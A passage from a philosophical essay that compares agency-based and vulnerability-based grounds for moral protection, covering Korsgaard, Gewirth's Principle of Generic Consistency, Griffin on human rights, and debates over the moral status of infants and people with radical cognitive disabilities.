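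An agent might still value only herself. In her earlier work, Korsgaard answered that reasons are essentially public. If a man is tormenting a stranger and the stranger asks how he would like it, he has to recognise that he would resent it as well as dislike it. Resentment implies that his own tormentor ought to stop, and if he can demand this simply because he is human, so can the stranger. Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, objects that hearing the stranger's words as a protest shows only that the stranger is the kind of being to whom moral duties apply. Korsgaard would still need a separate argument that there are such duties.

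Korsgaard now relies more on an analogy with citizenship. Someone who prizes her own intelligence may care nothing for anyone else's, because intelligence is a property she happens to like having. Citizenship, by contrast, gives a person standing to do certain things, such as vote. If I claim the right to vote here because I am a citizen, I must accept that your citizenship gives you the same right. Korsgaard thinks humanity works the same way. When the cellist treats her ends as good, she claims, as a rational being, the standing to decide what is worth pursuing. She must therefore grant the same standing to every other rational being, which means respecting their choices and sometimes helping them.

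This is a good reply to someone who makes claims on others but refuses to recognise theirs, though it has less force against someone who makes no claims. Korsgaard holds that choosing an end involves binding one's future self and expecting other people not to interfere. The claim about the future self is convincing, because a person who decides to write a book commits herself to working on days when she would rather not. The claim about other people is easier to doubt. A complete egoist might practise the cello, lock the door against interruptions, and have no opinion about whether anyone ought to stay out.

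Another doubt about the whole method is that even if agents can't avoid valuing their own agency, this may not show that agency is valuable. Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton have criticised Korsgaard's attempt to base the value of autonomous choice on a commitment, and *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) modifies her view to meet their objections. Korsgaard denies that value exists before anyone values anything. If she is right, value can have no firmer basis than an unavoidable commitment.

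The citizenship analogy also implies duties to oneself. Korsgaard compares developing one's talents to becoming a well-informed voter, and getting very drunk to voting drunk. A person who takes her standing seriously will look after the abilities she needs to exercise it. This explains why someone who respects choice should also care about children's education.

Korsgaard extends moral protection beyond beings who can choose rationally. People mostly pursue food, comfort, freedom from pain and the welfare of those they love, and they treat these things as good simply because they are good for them. She concludes that people value themselves as creatures for whom life can go well or badly, and not only as rational choosers. Life can go well or badly for other animals too, so she counts them as ends in themselves. On her view, a being must be capable of rational choice to take part in morality,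 but any being with a good of its own is protected by it. This brings her closer to the vulnerability-first views than her Kantian starting point might suggest.

### Gewirth's derivation

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth published an argument meant to bind even an amoralist, a person who pursues her own purposes and accepts no moral rules. The argument rests on "dialectically necessary" claims, which an agent can't reject without contradicting the fact that she is an agent. Beyleveld explains that to reject such a claim is to misunderstand what being an agent involves. People can and do act against such claims, just as they can hold contradictory beliefs.

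Facts about what people need don't seem to imply anything about how others ought to treat them. To avoid inferring rights from such facts, Gewirth argues from the agent's own point of view, asking what she has to accept, given that she is trying to achieve something. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows.

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to act with any general chance of success.
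3. I must therefore regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods, and hold that I must have them.
4. I must therefore hold that other people ought at least not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, or in other words that I have a right to them.
5. My sufficient reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes I want to achieve.
6. I must therefore accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being.

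"Good" in the first step means only that the agent thinks her purpose is worth achieving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who regards breaking into a house as good in this sense. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own informed and unforced choice, so violence, coercion, deception and addiction can all take it away.

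Gewirth divides well-being into three levels. Basic well-being covers what people need in order to act at all, such as life, health, food and mental balance. Nonsubtractive well-being covers what they need to keep their existing capacity to act, and theft, slander and broken promises all damage it. Additive well-being covers what they need to expand that capacity, including education, income and self-esteem. Someone who grounds protection in vulnerability would list many of the same goods, but Gewirth includes each one because people need it to act.

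The right the agent first claims is prudential, meaning she bases it on her own interest in achieving her purposes. It becomes moral only when she extends it to everyone else. Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to "act in accord with the generic rights" of the people her action affects, as well as her own. Generic rights are the rights to freedom and well-being. Besides not interfering with these goods, agents must help people who can't secure them for themselves, when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves.

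Gewirth also had an answer to the problem that agency comes in degrees, with some people planning better than others. *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* bases the right on having purposes that one wants to fulfil, and Gewirth thinks a normal adult either has such purposes or doesn't. An adult who plans badly therefore has the same rights as one who plans well, though Gewirth gives those who fall short of full agency rights only in proportion to the agency they have.

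Critics have questioned whether agents need freedom as broad as Gewirth supposes. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, imagines Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing rituals. Zeke needs to be able to perform them, but he has no use for the freedom to worship Marduk instead. If Baal cares only about bodily movements, Zeke might even be content for priests to control him through electrodes in his brain. Regan concludes that an agent need only value the freedoms her actual purposes require.

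Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, offers a reply to such cases. A prudent agent knows that her purposes may change, so she wants to protect her ability to pursue whatever she comes to care about. This applies well to most people, and especially to a thirteen-year-old, who will probably drop many of her present aims within a few years. It is a weaker answer to Regan, because Zeke might be certain that he will never change. Bauhn's reply also relies on a rich idea of prudence, while Gewirth's argument was supposed to need only the fact that someone acts for a purpose.

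### From need to right, and from my right to yours

Critics have concentrated on two later steps. In the first, the agent moves from needing freedom and well-being to claiming a right to them. Gewirth defends this step by supposing that an agent, Ann, denies having the right. If she has no right, it isn't true that other people ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone. They may then take these things away, so it is permissible for her not to have them. But Ann has already accepted that she must have them, so she contradicts herself.

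Bernard Williams objected in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that Ann's need gives her a reason to resist interference but doesn't necessarily give anyone else a reason to hold back. She can also refuse to say anything about what others may or may not do. She might fight hard against anyone who tried to enslave her and still not think they were doing wrong. Martin Golding similarly argued against Gewirth that an amoralist neither asserts nor denies that she has rights, because the word "rights" isn't part of her vocabulary.

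Gewirth replied that even an amoralist has to use the word "ought". Suppose Ann is in a burning house and can survive only by climbing out of a window. If she is rational and wants to live, she must think she ought to climb out. She must then think she ought to be free to do so, and therefore that other people ought not to stop her. Since she demands this for the sake of her own agency, she must regard it as something they owe her. Gewirth added that people can claim rights against others who have never agreed to respect them, as slaves have against their masters.

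This reply moves from what Ann ought to do to what other people ought to do, and that step is doubtful. A boxer who wants to win ought to keep out of the corner, but she doesn't conclude that her opponent ought to let her out of it. Gewirth could answer that winning a fight is optional, while life and freedom are conditions of having any purposes. That makes Ann's need much more urgent than the boxer's, but it doesn't explain how her need becomes a demand that others have reason to obey. The slave's claim against the master is convincing, but most of us already understand it as a moral claim, and Gewirth has yet to establish that it is one.

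Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, defends the step in another way. Suppose Ann happens to be completely impartial and is as concerned for another agent, Ben, as she is for herself. She already thinks she must defend her own freedom and well-being unless she is willing to lose them. She would then have to defend Ben's on the same terms, which amounts to granting him a right to them. Beyleveld infers that Ann's attitude towards her own needs already amounted to claiming a right, since she has only extended that attitude to Ben.

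The sceptic can again reply that when Ann takes on Ben's needs as if they were her own, she acquires a duty to Ben, and so Ben has a right against her. But if she thinks only about her own needs, she is the one who has to act, and nothing has yet put a duty on Ben. Beyleveld's example shows that impartial people must grant each other rights, but this conclusion seems to depend heavily on their impartiality.

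The other disputed step takes the agent from her own prudential right to a moral right that everyone has. Gewirth argues that she can't claim the right only for herself. If Ann claimed it only because she was clever, or belonged to a certain nation, she would have to accept that without this feature she would have no right. But the earlier steps require her to claim the right for as long as she is an agent. Being an agent must therefore be enough to have the right, so Ben, who is also an agent, has it too. Williams accepted this inference but thought the argument went wrong at an earlier step.

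Other critics, including Adina Schwartz and James Sterba, thought that generalising a prudential right produces only more prudential rights. On their view, Ann and Ben are each entitled to look after themselves, but neither has a duty to the other. R. M. Hare argued that if other people "prudentially ought" to do something, it must be in their own interest rather than Ann's. As Bauhn recounts, Gewirth replied that Hare had misplaced "prudentially". In his view, Ann speaks prudentially, with her own purposes in view, when she says that others ought to leave her alone.

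That reply clears up a misreading but leaves unclear what Ann means by "ought". If she is only demanding, for her own purposes, that others leave her alone, then generalising shows that everyone makes such demands, but it doesn't yet follow that anyone has to comply. If she means that others really have a reason to comply, then the universal right follows, but Gewirth needs something besides her own need to justify the claim. Bauhn tries to solve this by arguing that a prudent person identifies with the role of an agent in general, because she wants to succeed in all her future purposes as well as her present ones. But she could care about all her own purposes, present and future, without caring about anyone else's.

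Korsgaard raised a further worry that even if consistency did force Ann to respect Ben, she would owe this to herself and not to him, so the argument wouldn't show that Ben has moral status. Beyleveld answers that Ann must respect Ben because he is an agent, and that Ben can release her from the duty. Ben's power to release Ann is good evidence that she owes the duty to him, so Gewirth's side seems to have the stronger argument here.

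Gewirth probably doesn't refute the amoralist. His argument is much stronger against someone who already accepts that other people's needs count equally with her own. She would have to protect the general conditions of everyone's agency, on terms that each person controls. Beyleveld points out that anyone who accepts the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which proclaims all human beings equal in dignity and rights, has already accepted a very similar premise. White reports in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* that Gewirth's work attracted much attention between 1978 and 2000 and very little afterwards.

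### Griffin on human rights

James Griffin's *On Human Rights* (2008) addresses the problem that people agree on lists of human rights without agreeing on what justifies them. *Normative Agency and Cross-Cultural Human Rights in East Asia* (Corrigan and Cokelet, 2024) repeats the philosopher Jacques Maritain's story about a UNESCO meeting. When someone was surprised that people from such different cultures could agree on a list, a delegate replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Without a justification, it is hard to tell whether a newly proposed right belongs on the list, how much it requires, or which right should give way when two conflict.

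According to Griffin, human rights protect normative agency, the capacity to choose and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life. That conception needn't be a life plan or involve much self-examination. An agent needs only some ideas, even piecemeal ones, about what makes a life better or worse, though some of them must be reliable. The capacity grows by degrees during childhood, but he holds that everyone who has reached a basic threshold has human rights equally.

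He finds three things that a normative agent needs, and treats each as a basic human right.

- Autonomy is choosing one's own path through life without someone else dominating or controlling the choice. Indoctrination, manipulation and unthinking conformity all threaten it.
- Liberty is being free to follow the path one has chosen. Compulsion and constraint threaten it, and so does a severe shortage of options.
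- Minimum provision is having enough education, information and resources to make a real choice and act on it.

A person can have autonomy without liberty, as when a woman is in prison for political opinions she has thought out carefully. A man who has never questioned his parents' plans for him, and whom nobody would stop from leaving, has liberty but less autonomy. Griffin thinks autonomy should require more than informed consent to medical treatment does, but a person needn't have weighed every relevant reason correctly.

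Normative agency alone often doesn't settle the details of a right. Griffin considers whether a health authority could take one of his kidneys without his consent. He would be ill for a few weeks and could then go on living a recognisably human life, so agency doesn't determine exactly where his right to bodily security begins. He therefore adds another ground, "practicalities", which are general facts about human nature and societies, especially the limits of what people can understand and be motivated to do. Because people are poor at calculating distant consequences and readily find excuses, a firm rule that protects the body with a wide margin is safer than judging each case.

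Practicalities also limit the duties that rights create for other people. Because people have deep commitments to their families, work and causes, Griffin concludes that nobody has to keep giving until they are as badly off as those they help, although people with more resources have larger duties.

The account shortens the list of human rights by limiting what they protect. Cruft, in *Human Rights, Human Agency and Respect*, quotes Griffin's statement that they protect "only … the more austere life of a normative agent", not a fully flourishing one. A person has a right to the basic health care she needs to live as an agent, but not to treatment for every ailment. Riding a bus without paying is unfair to the other passengers but doesn't violate their human rights. Even an unjust fine on a rich man may not violate his human rights, strictly understood, because it doesn't affect his agency.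 Griffin also thinks infants have no human rights, though he allows that adults may have very weighty duties to them.

Some critics think the list is now too short, or that Griffin can keep certain items on it only with strained explanations. S. Matthew Liao and John Tasioulas argue that freedom from severe pain is a separate ground of human rights, and that the right against torture needs this ground. Griffin accepts that the pain is the most obvious thing wrong with torture, but thinks that torture is a human rights matter because of what it does to agency. This fits an interrogator who uses pain to break a prisoner's will better than it fits a guard who hurts a prisoner for amusement and wants nothing from him. The critics seem right that the pain itself is enough to make torture a human rights matter. Corrigan and Cokelet agree that human rights have several grounds and still regard normative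 agency as an especially important one, though they argue that different cultures can reasonably understand it differently.

Allen Buchanan raised a more damaging problem about slavery. Enslaved people usually keep the capacity to judge what makes life worthwhile and to make some choices accordingly. If human rights protect only the existence of this capacity, slavery needn't violate them. If they protect the opportunity to exercise it adequately, slavery clearly does, but then Griffin has to say how much opportunity is adequate, and his list of rights may grow again. Griffin replied that a society can set a threshold by asking what people in general need to live as normative agents. Cruft objects that this implies that enslaved people fall below the threshold and so aren't normative agents, which misdescribes people who govern their own wills under terrible constraint.

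### Wrongs that leave no one worse off

Cruft proposes that human rights require people to treat each other as agents, as well as to preserve each other's agency. On this view, an enslaved woman is still fully an agent, and slavery wrongs her because her owner treats her as though she weren't one. If agency were only a capacity to be protected, like health, an action that left it intact would give her no grounds for complaint. Cruft's view is that agency also gives her a standing that others must respect, so they can wrong her without damaging her agency.

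Cruft gives the example of a voyeur whose victim never finds out. Griffin thinks the voyeur doesn't inhibit the victim's agency, but he supports a general right to privacy because it best protects people from the intrusions they do discover. That seems to misidentify what is wrong with the voyeur's act. Cruft thinks the voyeur fails to respect the victim as someone who has reasons, because he knows or should know that she would reasonably object. The same explanation applies to a much worse case from John Gardner and Stephen Shute, in which a man rapes an unconscious woman who suffers no injury and never learns of it. Few people would deny that he wronged her, but an account that depends on her distress would have trouble explaining why.

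Consent is important for the same reason. A surgeon who removes a competent patient's appendix wrongs her if she refused the operation but not if she agreed to it, even if the result is the same. On Beyleveld's reading of Gewirth, a person can waive her generic rights, so an act does not violate them if she has given free and informed consent to it. Beyleveld finds similar reasoning in two 1997 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, which treated the use of a person's medical data without explicit consent as an interference with private life that needed justification, though the person might have lost nothing by it.

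Deception can also wrong someone who benefits from it. Suppose a man tells his friend that a job she wants has gone to someone else, because he thinks another job would suit her better. She takes the other job and is happy in it. Korsgaard compares force to depriving someone of a vote, and coercion and deception to tampering with the ballot. The friend did choose, but he had misled her about her options. A defender of vulnerability can say that he exposed her to a risk, or damaged a friendship that depends on trust. Both may be true, but she would have grounds for complaint even if the plan was certain to work and she never found out.

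Domination is a harder case, because vulnerability theorists can explain it well too. Goodin's objection to depending on someone else's discretion explains why a slave with a kind owner still has something to fear. An agency theorist adds that the owner wrongs her even if he will never be cruel, because he has taken the authority to decide how she lives.

Respect of this kind also covers everyday conduct. Cruft argues that when people do something that significantly affects an agent, they should normally explain themselves and listen to her, even if her agency isn't at risk. This makes the view more demanding than Griffin's and harder to limit, since every broken promise shows some disrespect for the person who relied on it. Cruft considers restricting human rights to the important aspects of agency, but admits that "important" is vague. This is a real problem for a theory of human rights,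 because Griffin wanted a definite list. It matters less for a general theory of what people owe each other, because a broken promise is wrong whether or not it violates a human right. If a daughter sold her competent elderly father's house at an excellent price and moved him somewhere warmer and safer without asking him, he would be entitled to an apology even if he came to like it there.

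## Whether infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities are protected

The daughter owes her father an apology because the decision about the house was his. A newborn makes no decisions, and a few people with very severe cognitive disabilities may not make any either. Yet most people think we owe both groups at least as much protection as we owe the father, and an agency theorist has to explain why.

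The problem comes from three claims that each look plausible:

1. Infants have full moral status.
2. Most animals do not.
3. Full moral status rests on a mental capacity that infants either lack or share with many animals.

The claims that infants have full moral status, that dogs don't, and that full status depends on having a certain capacity can't all be true. If the capacity is rational choice, infants don't qualify, and if it is the ability to feel pain, dogs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the claims about infants and dogs as common sense, along with the belief that people with severe cognitive disabilities have full status, and finds that no existing theory fully accounts for this combination.

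Most infants will develop the abilities on which agency theorists base moral protection, but some people may never do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the term "radical cognitive disability" for disabilities that limit or prevent the development of capacities such as self-consciousness and the ability to reason about what to do. This category is much narrower than intellectual disability in general, and whether a particular person belongs in it is very hard to establish. Many of the philosophers who first discussed such people were mainly interested in animals. As *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) recounts, they took for granted the common belief that these people are inviolable and used it to criticise common beliefs about animals. In medical research, for example, scientists perform painful and sometimes lethal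 experiments on primates, but they may not enrol a person who can't consent unless the person is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and a legal representative agrees.

Even an orphaned infant whom nobody wants has a claim not to be harmed, and a theory of moral status has to explain that claim by something about her. Killing a baby would devastate her parents and might make the killer more callous, but as the philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out, those are reasons for the sake of other people.

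### Griffin's two replies

Griffin argues that infants and people with advanced dementia or severe cognitive disabilities have no human rights. He thinks that others still have weighty obligations to all of them, and that their exclusion seems troubling because of a modern habit of turning every important moral matter into a matter of rights. He has a point, since a father who never comforts his crying baby does something badly wrong whether or not he violates a right. Ryland (2022), in *Whose rights are they anyway?*, finds two more specific replies in Griffin's book and argues that both fail.

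One reply is that children acquire human rights in stages, as they acquire agency. Ryland imagines a child, Anne, and a man with advanced dementia, Brad, whose present abilities are exactly alike. Anne is gaining agency and Brad is losing it. If Anne has some rights and Brad has none, the only basis for the difference is the direction in which each is changing, which Ryland considers as arbitrary as discrimination by sex or race. That comparison seems too harsh, because the direction affects what would help them, and Anne needs lessons that would be useless to Brad. But it's hard to see how the direction could affect whether anyone may hit them. Griffin could give both of them the rights that fit their present agency, though a newborn would still have almost none.

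The other reply is that excluded people may have different moral rights that are "just as good" in practice. Ryland asks whether these rights would, like human rights, be universal, secure a minimum standard of treatment and normally outweigh competing considerations. If they did not normally outweigh other considerations, a surgeon might be free to miss an infant's operation, but not an adult's, to keep a promise to a friend. Ryland argues that rights with all three features would either be human rights or make human rights redundant.

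Griffin could probably accept the second possibility. An infant's rights can be as strong as an adult's and still differ in content, since a newborn has no use for freedom of worship. But the infant's rights would then need their own ground, such as her capacity to suffer, which most adults also have. Normative agency would explain why adults have certain liberties, but no longer why people in general have a claim to the most basic protection.

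### Partial agents and possible agents

Gewirth gave partial agents, beings with only some of an agent's abilities, rights in proportion to their agency. Under his Principle of Proportionality, when a quality justifies a right, a being with less of the quality has less of the right. A three-year-old who can pursue simple purposes would have a good share of the rights to freedom and well-being, and a newborn would have very little.

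Beyleveld, who defends the rest of Gewirth's argument, rejects this step in *The moral status of the human embryo and fetus*. A quality can come in degrees without its benefits doing so. A candidate who wins forty per cent of the vote doesn't get forty per cent of the office. Beyleveld also argues that, because agents can waive the rights Gewirth derives, a being that can't waive anything can't have even a small share of one. It might have some other kind of protection, but Gewirth would need a separate argument for that. Even if the principle were sound, it would give an adult chimpanzee a larger share than a newborn, because the chimpanzee is much better at pursuing purposes.

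Beyleveld's own solution starts from the fact that nobody can observe another mind directly. If I treat an agent as a mere thing, I deny it every right it has, which is much worse than limiting my own freedom unnecessarily by treating a thing as an agent. Beyleveld concludes that I must count anything that behaves like an agent as one. A being that shows only some signs of agency might still be an agent, so I owe it protection in proportion to how likely that is. Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000), in *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action*, apply this reasoning to young children, people with cognitive disabilities, fetuses and animals.

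Beyleveld also treats potential as evidence of agency. If two beings behave alike but only one seems likely to develop into an agent, he thinks that one is more probably an agent already but unable to show it. When duties conflict, the more probable agent has priority. A doctor who can save either a pregnant woman or her fetus should therefore save the woman, unless she chooses otherwise. Beyleveld and Pattinson admit that the resulting duties are "unavoidably paternalistic", because an infant who really was an agent would be entitled to refuse protection but would have no way of doing so.

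John Coggon, in *Minding the Epistemic Gap*, argues that the problem of other minds is the wrong place to start. Beyleveld and Pattinson, in *Moral Precaution and the Limits of Knowledge*, reply that Coggon overlooks some of his own assumptions. A simpler objection is that the argument protects a baby in case it is secretly a rational agent, which is a strange reason to protect a baby. A nurse who picks up a crying newborn isn't guarding against that possibility, and if a perfect brain scan ruled it out, hardly anyone would think the nurse could now ignore the crying.

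Precaution is more convincing for an adult who can't speak or move. Research on consciousness has shown that some mental capacities are hard to detect from behaviour or brain activity, so there may well be more going on in such a person's mind than others can see. That is a good reason to treat people with apparently radical disabilities as having full moral status.

### Potential for moral personality

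John Rawls tied the claims of justice to moral personality, by which he meant the capacity for a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice, and he counted the potential for this capacity as enough. On this view, moral status still comes from agency, but a baby already has that status because she, unlike a puppy, will normally become an agent.

Feinberg objected to protecting babies on the basis of their potential agency, arguing that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Defenders can answer that a baby's potential is a real feature that she has now, unlike a candidate's hope of winning an election. That seems right, but they still have to explain why this feature matters as much as the agency it leads to. Beyleveld doubts that a follower of Gewirth could explain it. On Gewirth's argument, each agent must value what makes her an agent, but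 a merely potential agent isn't one yet, so an agent could deny that potential confers any status without contradicting herself. Some philosophers claim only that potential gives a being some moral status, but not full status. This is easier to defend, but it leaves babies with less status than most people think they have.

Basing protection on potential also includes and excludes the wrong beings. Most early embryos have potential, but many people who are sure that a baby has full status are much less sure about an embryo. An infant with a fatal illness may not have potential in the relevant sense, and neither may a person whose brain could never have developed the necessary abilities. Technology could also change which beings have it. Michael Tooley imagined a chemical that would allow kittens to develop human minds. If the chemical existed, every kitten would arguably have the same potential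 as a baby, even if nobody ever used it.

Some philosophers have extended the idea to cover people without this potential. Matthew Liao proposes that anyone with the genetic basis for moral agency has full status, even if injury or illness prevents it from developing. Shelly Kagan suggests that it matters morally that a disabled person could have had typical human abilities. David DeGrazia replies that this makes moral status look like compensation for bad luck. He seems right that misfortune can justify extra help but not a higher status.

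Another option is to give full moral status to every member of a rational species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Korsgaard, in an earlier essay, regarded infants and people with severe cognitive impairments as rational agents in roughly this sense. But Jeff McMahan describes a case in which scientists make some chimpanzees much more intelligent. If these "Superchimps" came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, rationality would be normal for the species, and an ordinary chimpanzee would gain full status without changing. It's hard to see why the abilities of other animals should make such a difference to how people may treat this one.

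### Taking part in being raised

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum base a baby's moral status on something she can already do. They compare her to a beginner at the piano who picks out simple sequences of notes. They think the beginner is playing incompletely rather than badly, because she presses the keys in order to master the instrument. Similarly, when a baby smiles back at her father, she is beginning to follow a rule, and he is helping her become someone who can reason. Jaworska and Tannenbaum regard this exchange as an incomplete form of the reasoning that gives adults their status.

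The status depends on the baby's capacity to take part in such a relationship, so she needn't be in one, just as a woman who can play squash keeps that ability when she has no opponent. An abandoned baby therefore has the same status as a cherished one, and strangers have as much reason as parents to respect a baby's status.

Dogs also play games with people, but Jaworska and Tannenbaum exclude them by adding two conditions. It must be reasonable for the person doing the rearing to aim to develop sophisticated mental abilities, and the games must be a workable way to do so. A dog meets neither condition, because it can flourish without such abilities and games will not develop them.

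The parents of a severely disabled boy may know that he will never acquire these abilities either. Jaworska and Tannenbaum argue that the parents can still use the goal as a standard. They want him to flourish, and human flourishing includes sophisticated thought, so they look for the nearest thing to it that he can manage. This argument covers many people whom an argument from potential leaves out, but not those who can't imitate such activities even in a rudimentary way. It also establishes only that babies have a higher moral status than dogs, which may still be less than full status.

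Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, argue that the result depends too much on how one defines flourishing. One of the two definitions Jaworska and Tannenbaum allow measures an individual against normal members of its species. Timmerman and Fischer imagine Anomaly, a girl born to human parents with a mutation so large that she belongs genetically to a new species. She looks human, and her mind will never develop beyond that of an average two-year-old. Since that is normal for her species, by this definition she doesn't need sophisticated thought to flourish. She would therefore have a lower status than a human girl with the same mind.

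The other definition measures an individual against the highest abilities it has ever had, or has ever had the genetic potential to develop. Suppose a scientist edits a newborn puppy's genes one morning so that he could grow up to be a person, then changes her mind over lunch and reverses the procedure. The puppy becomes an ordinary dog. Since he once had the potential, he would seem to have a higher moral status than a nearly identical dog that never did. Timmerman and Fischer think that one morning of altered genes can't make this difference. For the same reason, they doubt that it matters whether a disabled child once had the genetic potential for typical abilities.

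These cases are far-fetched, but they reveal a weakness in Jaworska and Tannenbaum's account of disability. The disabled boy's status depends on a comparison with other people or with what he might have been, not just on what he is like. The objection is weaker when applied to healthy babies, because their parents have a goal they can expect to achieve. For babies, Jaworska and Tannenbaum's account is probably the best answer agency theorists have.

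### The vulnerability answer

Someone who grounds moral protection in vulnerability can include infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities without a special argument. A newborn can be cold and hungry, and a man with advanced dementia can be frightened and in pain, and neither has to show any ability to reason in order to be protected.

But a newborn calf also gets cold and hungry and feels pain. So a vulnerability theorist must either give up the claim that most animals lack full moral status or add something that distinguishes people from other animals. Many philosophers who base moral status on simple capacities are happy to include animals. They argue that equal status doesn't require identical treatment, because beings with the same status can have different interests. A woman who dies loses her plans and friendships, while a bird probably loses much less. Elizabeth Harman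 similarly argues that we have stronger reason not to harm a baby than a cat, because the baby has a much richer future to lose.

This explains most cases, but not that of a baby who has only weeks to live. She and a dog may have similar interests in comfort and freedom from pain, yet most people would think it far worse to use the baby than the dog in a painful experiment. Someone who relies on vulnerability alone has to say either that the two experiments are equally wrong or that something besides vulnerability accounts for the difference.

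Degrees of vulnerability don't explain the difference either. A field mouse faces many more dangers than a child in a warm house, but hardly anyone thinks the mouse has a stronger claim to protection. Vulnerability can show who needs help most urgently, but how much a harm matters also depends on what the victim would lose, and perhaps on who the victim is.

### Kittay and McMahan

Kittay thinks relationships can ground full moral status. If being someone's child is enough, comparing the mental abilities of her daughter Sesha with a chimpanzee's is beside the point. In a 2005 article, Kittay also doubts that the comparison makes sense. Asked whether some humans have the cognition of an animal, she answers, "I do not know what that means." She observes that some people with severe cognitive disabilities clearly appreciate music.

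McMahan argues in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* that it makes sense to compare human and animal minds. A fetus that has just become conscious has less developed capacities than an adult chimpanzee, but within a few years the child's capacities are much greater. Because they grow gradually, they are probably comparable to the chimpanzee's at some stage. A genetic defect or an injury could stop development at or before that stage, so McMahan thinks it very likely that some people have minds no more developed than those of certain animals.

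He also argues that mental capacities determine moral status. When he asks students why it would be worse to kill one of them than a squirrel, they mention self-consciousness, planning, language and knowing right from wrong. He can't recall any student mentioning membership in the human species. On his view, a person with a purely physical disability has the same moral status as everyone else, but a person who has never had these mental capacities and could never develop them has a lower status.

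McMahan still thinks such a person has claims on others. He distinguishes how much well-being someone has from how well off she is, which he measures against what her own capacities make possible. Equality then requires others to help her do as well within her range as they do within theirs. He rejects the more common practice of measuring her against the human norm, because that norm can change. If early humans had much simpler minds, the norm rose as their descendants grew more intelligent, and measuring against it would imply that early humans' lives became worse in retrospect.

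McMahan's view implies that killing a radically disabled person would be no worse, as far as her own status is concerned, than killing an animal with a similar mind. McMahan would make this conclusion less shocking mainly by improving the treatment of animals. But as long as society permits some harmful experiments on animals, his view gives no reason based on moral status to forbid the same experiments on people with comparable capacities. He limits the argument to people without the potential for higher capacities. If status depends on present capacities, though, a healthy newborn also has low status unless her potential raises it.

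McMahan suspects that belief in equal status is weaker than people claim. He notes that egalitarians don't demand large transfers of resources to people with radical cognitive limitations, even though such people have little access to many of life's goods. This is weak evidence, because many countries already spend far more than average on care for people with the most severe disabilities, and a parent such as Kittay would presumably ask for more.

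Kittay's view also has problems. Relationships normally give special reasons only to the people in them, while moral status should also bind outsiders, such as the intelligent Martian of philosophers' examples, who has no tie to human families. Kittay can answer that everyone should respect the fact that Sesha is somebody's child, but a puppy is also some mother's child. If only human parents count, the view comes close to basing moral status on membership of the human species, and if being loved and cared for is enough, many pets qualify too.

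The dispute therefore depends partly on how much weight to give a strong moral conviction. Kittay holds that no argument should persuade people to allow painful experiments on someone who can't consent and won't benefit. Other philosophers add that they are more certain that all human beings are equal than of any premise used to argue otherwise. McMahan replies that firm convictions still need scrutiny when they conflict with other beliefs. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) argues that neither theory alone adequately supports its author's conclusion. That seems fair, since Kittay's explanation is less credible than her conclusion, and McMahan's conclusion is harder to accept than his reasoning is to follow.

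### What a child's potential explains

A child's potential is more useful for working out what adults should do for her than for explaining why she matters. It explains why a six-year-old should learn to read even if she would rather not, and why adults have no duty to educate a cat.

Some of these duties are duties to the adult she will become. Beyleveld gives the example of a pregnant woman who smokes. Even if the fetus has no moral status, smoking may damage the agent it will develop into, and that agent's rights count against smoking. The same reasoning applies to lead paint in a nursery, since a two-year-old who swallows the flakes may have trouble learning at twenty.

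An argument based on duties to a future adult works only if that adult will exist. Beyleveld accepts that the argument doesn't, by itself, protect a fetus from abortion, because no later agent would exist to suffer the loss. The same argument would explain why nobody may injure a baby who will grow up, but not why nobody may kill her. Adults must therefore owe something to the baby herself.

If a seven-year-old has a fatal illness and won't live to be ten, nobody can justify her lessons by the career she might have. She may still want to learn to read because she likes stories, and her teacher has good reason to help her. She can also make some choices, such as which friends to invite to her birthday party, and adults should respect those choices because they matter to her now.

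The interests of the child and the future adult can also conflict. Suppose a coach makes an eight-year-old gymnast train thirty hours a week, and she is miserable. At twenty-five she may be glad of the medals, but the coach still owes the eight-year-old a justification, and her later gratitude isn't enough to provide it.

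## Whether vulnerability creates duties or only points to them

The gymnast's coach could injure her, exhaust her or put her off sport for life. Someone who grounds protection in vulnerability takes this as the reason the coach must treat her carefully. Critics object that her vulnerability is only a fact about what could happen to her. To get from that fact to a duty, one also has to know which harms matter and why.

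People are often vulnerable to others who have no duty to protect them. A baker is vulnerable to a rival who opens across the street, but the rival doesn't have to keep his prices high for her sake. A man who proposes marriage is vulnerable to the woman he asks, and a burglar hiding in a shed is vulnerable to the neighbour who has seen him. The rival, the woman and the neighbour all have great power over someone else's interests, but none of them has to use it to protect that person.

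Mackenzie and colleagues distinguish two views of how vulnerability relates to obligation. On the source view, which they find in Goodin and Kittay, vulnerability itself creates the obligation. On the signal view, it alerts people to obligations that rest on something else, such as harm or need. They consider the signal view more plausible, though they don't argue for it. An essay in America, a Jesuit magazine, presents the source view in nearly its strongest form, describing vulnerability as "prior to all other claims on us".

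Samia Hurst's work on medical research, which Rogers and colleagues discuss, shows how the signal view works in practice. Hurst thinks vulnerability creates no specific duties but helps an ethics committee find the people who are more likely to be wronged in a study. Suppose a study includes a woman with a rare disease who lives in a small town. The researchers owe every participant confidentiality, but her neighbours could easily recognise her from a published description, so the committee should check that description with particular care.

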